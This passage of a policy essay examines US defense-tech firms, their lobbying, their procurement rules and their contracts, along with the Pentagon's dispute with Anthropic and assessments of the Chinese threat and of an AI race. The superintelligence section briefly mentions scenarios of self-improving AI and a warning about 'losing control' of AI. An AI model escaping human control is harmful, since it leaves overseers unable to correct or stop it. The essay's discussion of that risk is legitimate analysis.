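Much of this demand came from wars that did not involve China. When war with Iran began, the Army bought 13,000 of the company's Merops interceptors within about eight days, the Army secretary told Congress (Inside Unmanned Systems, *Army Deploys Ukraine-Tested Merops Interceptor at Scale to Counter Iranian Shahed Drones*, 2026). The Army had also sent Merops to Poland and Romania, according to Hepburn's *G‑TEAD Delivers Rapid Counter‑Drone Capability to NATO’s Eastern Flank* (2026).

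The Pentagon's ban on Chinese parts helped decide which startups could win contracts in its drone competition, but it did not increase the $300 million available. Most of the competing startups failed to meet the condition, according to The Information's *Drone Startups Backed By Eric Schmidt and the Trump Family*.

### A "Manhattan Project" for AI

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like" program to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with humanlike reasoning and adaptability. The proposal was one of 32 recommendations, The Washington Times (2024) reported. The commission also wanted the Pentagon to give such work its top priority rating, according to SpaceNews.

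One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, was a senior adviser to Palantir and later became an undersecretary of state in the second Trump administration. His Palantir role gave him an interest in military spending on AI, but it is weak evidence that the company shaped the proposal. He was one member of a bipartisan commission, and most of the money would probably have gone to companies that train large AI models, while Palantir mainly builds software around models that others have trained.

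### Revenue, lobbying and appointments

Palantir and Anduril are still small next to the prime contractors, but they lobby heavily for their size. The table uses the Brennan Center's figures for revenue and lobbying, and the last column shows the ratio of the two.

| Company | Defense revenue, fiscal 2025 | Lobbying, 2025 | Lobbying per $1 million of defense revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palantir | $903 million | $4.4 million | $4,900 |
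| Anduril | $912 million | $1.7 million | $1,900 |
| RTX | $35 billion | $10.6 million | $300 |
| Lockheed Martin | $76 billion | $11.7 million | $150 |

Palantir spent about 30 times as much on lobbying per dollar of defense revenue as Lockheed Martin. This ratio somewhat overstates the difference, because a Washington office takes up a larger share of a small company's revenue and some of Palantir's lobbying concerns its other business. The older contractors still spend more in total.

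In February 2026 Palantir had a market value of $324 billion, more than four of the five primes. A funding round that year valued Anduril at $60 billion, twice its valuation the year before.

Announced contract sizes can misrepresent what the companies earn. The Army's 2025 agreement with Palantir allows for up to $10 billion over ten years, but the Brennan Center's appendix shows only $71 million committed so far. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists puts Palantir's Pentagon income since 2008 at "at least $1.4 billion", which seems low given $903 million in a single year and is best read as a minimum. The appendix's incomplete list of Palantir defense contracts shows about $1.5 billion in commitments. Both totals probably omit some spending, since intelligence agencies within the Pentagon can classify what they spend on AI.

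The Bulletin also examined nine AI companies with Pentagon business. The Defense Department set aside more than $5.8 billion for them in the last fiscal year, well under 1 percent of its budget. Between 2022 and 2024, the companies and their employees raised their donations to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy by about 60 percent. Their spending on defense lobbying grew from about $650,000 to $7.7 million over a decade.

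Several people from the industry now hold government posts. Michael Obadal, a former senior director at Anduril, became undersecretary of the Army in 2025. The deputy secretary of defense, Stephen Feinberg, ran a private equity firm that invests heavily in military contractors. The Army made Shyam Sankar of Palantir and three other technology executives reserve lieutenant colonels to advise it on AI.

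Obadal has said he will stay out of most matters that affect Anduril's finances and give up his remaining stock. The Army says the four executives will have no part in its contracts with companies. These safeguards deal mainly with favors to a particular company and less with general purchasing rules.

### Other Transaction agreements

The most important of these rules concern Other Transaction agreements, which are exempt from most standard contracting requirements. NASA first used them in the 1950s, and the Pentagon long used them mostly for research and prototypes. In the defense act for fiscal year 2016, Congress let the Pentagon move a successful prototype into production without another competition, so a startup could go from a demonstration to steady income without years of waiting.

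Pentagon spending through these agreements rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. Schmidt praised them to Congress in 2018, and Sankar asked the Pentagon to use them more in 2023. In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made them one of two preferred ways to buy software. The Bulletin describes his wider overhaul of purchasing as the culmination of what Sankar and others had long sought.

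The order of events suggests that the companies were pushing for more of something officials had already started. Congress changed the law before Anduril existed, and Lauren Dailey, a Pentagon purchasing specialist, saw how useful the change could be. Most of the growth came before Hegseth's order. The primes have also received most of the money, because the legal definition of a "nontraditional" contractor is loose enough to include them.

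The public can't easily check whether the agreements work. The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2021 and 2022 that the department did not know how many it had or what they were worth, and congressional auditors still found poor records in 2025. The annual list sent to Congress is not public. Frank Kendall, who ran Pentagon purchasing under President Obama and encouraged some use of the agreements, told the Bulletin that they are also a perfect way to arrange sweetheart deals.

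Other exemptions help the newer companies directly. A 1962 law makes contractors certify their costs when there is too little competition to keep prices down. Congress has exempted most companies new to defense work, and the Pentagon has treated licenses for Palantir's Maven targeting software as a commercial product, which exempts them too. The Brennan Center objects that the military needs features few civilian customers buy, so commercial prices are a poor guide to what it should pay.

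The companies have probably influenced rules like these more than total spending. NSCAI won many changes to the law but much less defense money than it wanted. The total defense budget grew by more than 13 percent in fiscal year 2026, to $1 trillion, but the $5.8 billion for the Bulletin's nine companies equals only about a twentieth of that increase. This comparison would miss any money that warnings about China may have helped win for the primes too.

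The companies had allies in government, even on purchasing rules, long before they had much power. On September 10, 2001, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld complained that regulations were driving businesses away from the Pentagon.

### The Pentagon as customer

Pentagon leaders were asking Silicon Valley for help before most of today's AI contractors had much to sell. In 2015 Defense Secretary Ash Carter went to Stanford University and announced a new office to buy commercial technology quickly. His deputy, Robert Work, had developed a strategy to use AI and automation to stay ahead of China and Russia. Carter also recruited Schmidt to advise the Pentagon.

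Work later became vice chair of NSCAI and joined SCSP's board. Some of what NSCAI told the government about China was therefore an idea he had developed inside the Pentagon. This weakens the argument that the industry talked a reluctant Pentagon into the AI race and better fits Eisenhower's warning about shared interests.

Companies have sometimes been reluctant to work with the Pentagon. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone video, and Google did not renew its contract. The Pentagon continued the project with other suppliers.

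The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, shows how much power the buyer can have. The military reportedly used Claude in its January 2026 attack on Venezuela. A standoff followed over whether Anthropic could forbid the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted that it be free to use Claude for any lawful military purpose, and then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

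In September 2026, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). A California court had found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*).

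The Pentagon could risk the fight because it had other suppliers. In the spring of 2026, Google, OpenAI and several other companies agreed to provide AI for its classified networks. Palantir would be harder to replace, because Maven now has its own long-term funding in the defense budget and commands across the military use Palantir's software to run it.

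## Whether the threat is exaggerated and the remedy fits it

Warnings about China usually combine several claims: that it may attack Taiwan by about 2027, that its armed forces are catching up in military AI, that its companies' AI models are close behind, and that its government is racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The evidence is much better for some than for others, and a person can accept one without the rest.

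### Taiwan and 2027

The 2027 date comes from estimates of when China would be able to invade Taiwan, but public debate often treated it as the date when China would invade. The table below shows what American officials have said. It draws on Altman's *China's Confidence It Can Take Taiwan Is Growing* (2026); the Department of War's latest annual report on China, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025); and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026), an account of the intelligence agencies' yearly threat assessment.

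| Date | Source | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Adm. Philip Davidson, then US commander in the Pacific | Estimated when China could be ready to try to seize Taiwan |
| 2023 | William Burns, then CIA director | Xi Jinping has told the PLA to be ready by 2027 to invade successfully |
| December 2025 | Pentagon | China expects to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027 |
| March 2026 | Intelligence agencies | China does not plan to invade in 2027 and has no "fixed timeline" for unification |
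| December 2026 | Adm. Samuel Paparo, US commander in the Pacific | Avoids the 2027 date, but says China's confidence is growing |

These statements are compatible, because a country can prepare to win a war without planning to start one. According to the intelligence agencies, Chinese officials think an amphibious invasion would carry a high risk of failure. ODNI (2026), the office that oversees the agencies, told the Senate that China would probably keep working toward a peaceful takeover.

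Sankar told senators that Xi wanted his forces ready before the end of the decade, a slightly more cautious claim than the CIA director had made two years earlier. On this point he was repeating officials without exaggerating. But he goes well beyond them in *Mobilize*, where he wonders whether a third world war has already started.

The intelligence assessment may itself be biased, since officials can have political reasons to play a threat down as well as up. It came out as President Trump was taking a softer line on China, and the public version did not explain its reasoning, according to The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026). The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argued that the agencies had understated China's Taiwan strategy.

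China also has options short of invasion, so a forecast that it won't invade in 2027 does little to rule out a blockade. The Department of War lists missile strikes and possibly a blockade among these options, and counted 38 joint air and naval patrols near Taiwan in 2024. It also noted that Chinese leaders had repeatedly left the phrase "peaceful unification" out of major speeches, although a government office later said this was still the basic policy.

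### How strong the PLA is

China's forces are growing quickly. Paparo said in December 2026 that they had added more than 30 warships, 200 fighters and 800 ballistic missiles in the previous 18 months. China had 274 satellites in 2021 and has more than 1,200 now.

Critics of the China warnings often point out that the United States spends far more on its military. In 2024 it accounted for 37 percent of the world's military spending and China for 12 percent, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. But the American total pays for forces all over the world, while China can concentrate on its own region. China's announced budget also leaves a lot out. The Department of War estimates that China spent $304 billion to $377 billion in 2024, compared with the $231 billion Beijing announced.

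The United States may have no lead in equipment spending. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* cites a consultancy's estimate that the PLA spent about $158 billion on procurement in 2024, roughly $6 billion more than the Pentagon. China doesn't publish this figure, so the estimate could be well off. If it is close, the three-to-one American lead in total spending is a poor guide to which country is buying more weapons.

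Good equipment doesn't guarantee that an army can fight. Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026), in *Peace Disease*, drew on interviews with military personnel from six places that deal with the PLA, including Taiwan, Japan and India. They call China a formidable challenge, but they also complain that studies of the PLA "overwhelmingly focus on improvements and strengths". They found these weaknesses:

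- Each unit has both a commander and a political commissar, who may disagree in combat.
- Xi has purged many senior officers, and may be replacing them with loyal ones instead of capable ones.
- The navy is poor at finding submarines.
- The PLA could struggle to hit targets it had not chosen in advance.
- Corruption has probably led to defective weapons and faked training records.

Most of these weaknesses would hurt China more in an invasion, where the army, navy and air force have to work together under fire, than in a missile attack on airfields at known locations. They therefore cast more doubt on China's ability to take Taiwan easily than on its ability to do great damage to American bases. Erickson (2026), in *Latest Pentagon Report*, reads the Pentagon's evidence as showing disruption and progress at the same time.

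*Peace Disease* is useful as a second opinion because a foundation, not a weapons company, paid for it. Some of its recommendations could still benefit Anduril. Jones and colleagues want the United States to exploit China's weakness under water by building large numbers of cheap uncrewed submarines, which Anduril makes.

### AI in the Chinese armed forces

The PLA clearly wants AI. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, covering command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting. The projects range from drone swarms to deepfake tools, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*.

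An army may request proposals for technology it can't yet use. The Department of War described the AI features that Chinese companies displayed at the 2024 Zhuhai Airshow as either "aspirational" or modest. Uncrewed systems that supposedly used AI to navigate generally still needed a person to program fixed targets or steer them remotely. However, Chinese AI has improved a lot since 2024, so this evidence is getting old.

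*China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reviewed 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and found frequent concern among Chinese specialists that the PLA trailed the American military. The specialists complained about data, high-end sensors and weak testing, according to CSET's *Key Takeaways*. Chinese engineers who want funding have as much reason to praise American AI as American companies have to praise China's, so the articles may exaggerate the gap.

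Political fear could make the data problem worse. An article published by the Royal Australian Air Force argues that purges and political pressure distort the information that PLA AI systems rely on. If officers fake their maintenance records, for example, software that uses those records to plan operations will assign ships that don't work.

China's arms industry also looks less dynamic than Sankar suggests. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* finds that state-owned companies and research institutions with old ties to the PLA still lead, although the 2,857 AI contract awards it covers went to a broad base of 1,560 organizations. The Department of War says the state-owned companies that dominate Chinese defense lack competition and have little incentive to cut costs, which is almost exactly Sankar's complaint about the American primes.

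CSET argues that the PLA's fast prototyping is a reason for the Pentagon to reform its purchasing, which the companies want. It also recommends against loosening export controls, a remedy the companies don't sell, because the PLA is seeking advanced chips designed in the United States and looser controls would help it. The US government has nevertheless let Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Anyone who thinks Chinese military AI is an emergency should probably object to those sales before supporting more drone purchases.

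### The gap between AI models

In 2021 NSCAI warned that China could lead the world in AI within a decade. Just over halfway through that decade, the best publicly available models are still American, but their lead is short. AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models in early December. Kimi is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, while people can use a closed model only through its maker. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found a longer gap between the two kinds of model in cybersecurity.

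NSCAI was right that China could compete at the top. We don't yet know whether China will lead by 2031, and the forecast will be hard to judge even then, because the commissioners made it conditional on current trends and the United States later restricted chip sales and spent heavily on AI. If the United States is still ahead in 2031, the commissioners can say that it took their advice. Both estimates of the gap also cover only publicly available models, and companies in either country may be holding back better ones.

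A three-month gap between models is weak evidence of who would win a war. Suppose new software lets a commander find 100 enemy ships a day instead of 50, but there are only enough missiles to attack 20. The software may help the commander pick the best 20, but it can't increase the number of attacks. It also needs satellite images and a network that can withstand jamming. An older model connected to a large stock of missiles could easily be more useful than the newest model without one.

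Open-weight models make the comparison even less useful, because the American military can also download Chinese models such as Kimi. Model quality matters most in cyber operations, where the weapon is software and an attacker may need only one weakness that the defender hasn't found. According to the Department of War, Chinese state-linked hackers were already using AI in 2024 to study networks and refine commands.

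### Whether China is racing for superintelligence

A lead of a few months could matter enormously if AI began to improve itself. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this view the "dominance doctrine". In this scenario, AI takes over more of the work of AI research, so the leading country moves faster and its lead grows. That country then uses its AI to invent weapons or disable its rival's defenses, and nobody can catch up.

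Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argues in a book chapter, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, that China is not running this race. He writes that the story that it is running is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote him with approval in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They note that China's government doesn't publicly talk or act as if it were trying to build superintelligence first, and that neither country has imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. Much of the lobbying comes from American technology companies. Rendall and colleagues think some of the people involved believe what they say and others may be exaggerating on purpose.

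One reply is that China openly wants to lead in AI. Defense One (2026) reports that the intelligence agencies say China has a "multifaceted, national-level strategy" to displace the United States by 2030. But a country can lead by using AI throughout its economy, as the agencies say China is doing, without trying to build superintelligence.

Another reply is that Chinese companies may be racing even if their government is not. Alibaba's chief executive has called artificial general intelligence the company's main objective. This is a fair point, since companies do most of the racing in the United States too, but it doesn't show that Beijing has made superintelligence a national goal. China could also have a secret program, but suspicion alone would justify almost any accusation.

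Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts part of the dominance doctrine, granting in a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues that AI could plausibly reach a point where the leader can hold its advantage indefinitely. He disagrees mainly about what China is doing now, and he seems to be right on the public evidence.

His argument weakens the 2024 proposal for a "Manhattan Project" more than it weakens the case for Palantir or Anduril, which rests on factories and missiles. It also applies less well to Eric Schmidt than one might expect, because *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he wrote with two co-authors in 2025, warned that a race could push officials to accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" of AI rather than fall behind a rival.

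### Freymann and Halem on production

*The Arsenal of Democracy* (Freymann and Halem, 2026) makes the best case for taking China seriously without accepting the companies' whole argument. Freymann and Halem think the United States would probably win a large war with China today, at great cost, but that its margin is shrinking. They think the country still has better technology in many areas but can't produce enough of it, so they don't blame a lack of innovation.

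Missiles are their clearest example. The United States has only about 400 of its long-range anti-ship missiles, and its forces could run out of missiles within weeks of heavy fighting. China has thousands of precision missiles and can quickly make thousands more. Freymann and Halem write that Kennedy exaggerated the missile gap of his time but today's gap "is real". Paparo says the war with Iran has left most of the anti-ship weapons untouched, although he needs more of several other types.

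They agree with Anduril on much of this. They want thousands of drones that commanders can risk losing, longer contracts for munitions, public investment in rocket motors, and much wider use of Other Transaction agreements. But they think the most important investment is in the yards that build nuclear submarines. The Navy has fewer than 50 attack submarines and needs 66. The yards deliver 1.2 a year, so closing the gap would take more than 13 years even if the Navy retired none. Neither Palantir nor Anduril builds these submarines. Software might help a shipyard schedule its work, but it won't replace retiring welders.

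Freymann and Halem are also wary of "killer apps". In the late nineteenth century, many strategists thought that small, cheap torpedo boats would make the battleship obsolete. The big navies built a new kind of ship to destroy the boats and kept their battleships. Freymann and Halem likewise expect drones to join older weapons rather than replace them. As a warning against betting everything on new technology, they cite Donald Rumsfeld's attempt to remake the military in the 2000s, which they say followed mostly the right trends but produced key programs years late and far over budget.

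Freymann and Halem make a similar criticism of Replicator, the plan for cheap autonomous weapons that Kathleen Hicks announced in 2023. They think such programs could become "expensive science projects" unless commanders work out how they would use the weapons in a war.

Freymann and Halem want more defense spending, but they say the country does not need to double its defense budget. They would rather cut weak programs, such as the Littoral Combat Ship, and move the money elsewhere. Brose and Sankar could agree with that, but the two pairs disagree about how much of the problem Brose and Sankar's products can solve.

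### How the weapons have performed

Anduril's record is mixed. In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen drone boats using the company's software had failed in a Navy test off California. An engine on Fury, its uncrewed jet, was damaged on the ground, and a test of an anti-drone system started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. Anduril replied that such problems are normal in weapons development. This is a fair point, since companies test weapons to find faults, and Fury made its first flight in October 2025.

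The report from Ukraine is more worrying because it involves a product that Anduril was already selling and that was used in combat. According to the Journal, Ukraine's security service stopped using Anduril's Altius attack drones in 2024 because they crashed and missed their targets. The reported failures weaken Anduril's claim that buying finished products spares the government most of the risk, since a finished product can still fail when an enemy jams it.

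Software has had problems too. In September 2025 an internal Army memo, which Reuters reported, said an early version of a battlefield network from Anduril, Palantir and other companies posed a very high security risk, partly because the Army could not control who saw which data. Anduril said the memo described an outdated version.

Perennial Autonomy's Merops interceptor, which Ukraine used before the US Army did, is probably the strongest success among the companies in Schmidt's circle. The Army placed a large order during the war with Iran, but it could have been either satisfied or in a hurry, so independent figures on how often the interceptor hits its target would be better evidence that it works. Freymann and Halem describe how defenders use up expensive missiles on cheap drones, a problem that Merops addresses cheaply.

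Success in Ukraine may not carry over to Taiwan. Most small drones in Ukraine fly a few miles across a land front, and engineers can change them within weeks. American forces in the Pacific would have to cover great distances over water, with supplies coming through a few ports and airfields that China can hit. Drones launched from Taiwan would avoid some of this difficulty if they were on the island before the war started.

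The new weapons are so far a small part of American defense. The $13.4 billion that the Pentagon requested for autonomous systems in fiscal year 2026 equals about 1.3 percent of the $1 trillion defense budget. That limits the waste if critics are right and the technology disappoints. It also means that AI weapons on this scale can't make up for a shortage of submarines and missiles.

### Whether arming provokes China

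In a "security dilemma," each country arms to protect itself and frightens the other into arming too. Rendall and colleagues fear this will happen with superintelligence. They argue that China may not be racing to build it now, but may feel forced to start if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way.

There is some evidence that China reacts to what the United States does. According to the Department of War, Chinese leaders believe that both American parties want to contain their country. They have objected strongly to American missile deployments in the Philippines and to limits on chip sales. China is trying to make its own chips partly because of those limits, though it wanted to depend less on foreign technology long before they were imposed.

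Paparo believes the opposite about conventional weapons. He called China "undeterrable" in its military buildup and said it would expand its forces for as long as it could afford to, though he still thinks the United States can deter an attack on Taiwan. If he is right about the buildup, American restraint would gain little. His view and the earlier one could both be correct, since China might have settled its plans for its navy but not for superintelligence.

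The type of weapon also matters. An interceptor that shoots down drones does not threaten anyone's territory. But Jones and colleagues recommend attacking the PLA's command networks in wartime to confuse its leaders, and a Chinese general who expected such an attack might want to strike first in a crisis.

AI capabilities are harder to assess than missile numbers. Satellite photographs ended the argument over Soviet launchers in 1961, but they cannot show how well a targeting program works. Rendall and colleagues point out that two countries could therefore go to war each believing that it had the better AI. Faster weapons would also leave leaders less time to discover the mistake. Direct talks between the US and Chinese militaries might reduce this danger, and the Pentagon says it wants more of them. But at the end of 2024, the PLA turned down both a meeting with the US defense secretary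 and a call from the top US general.
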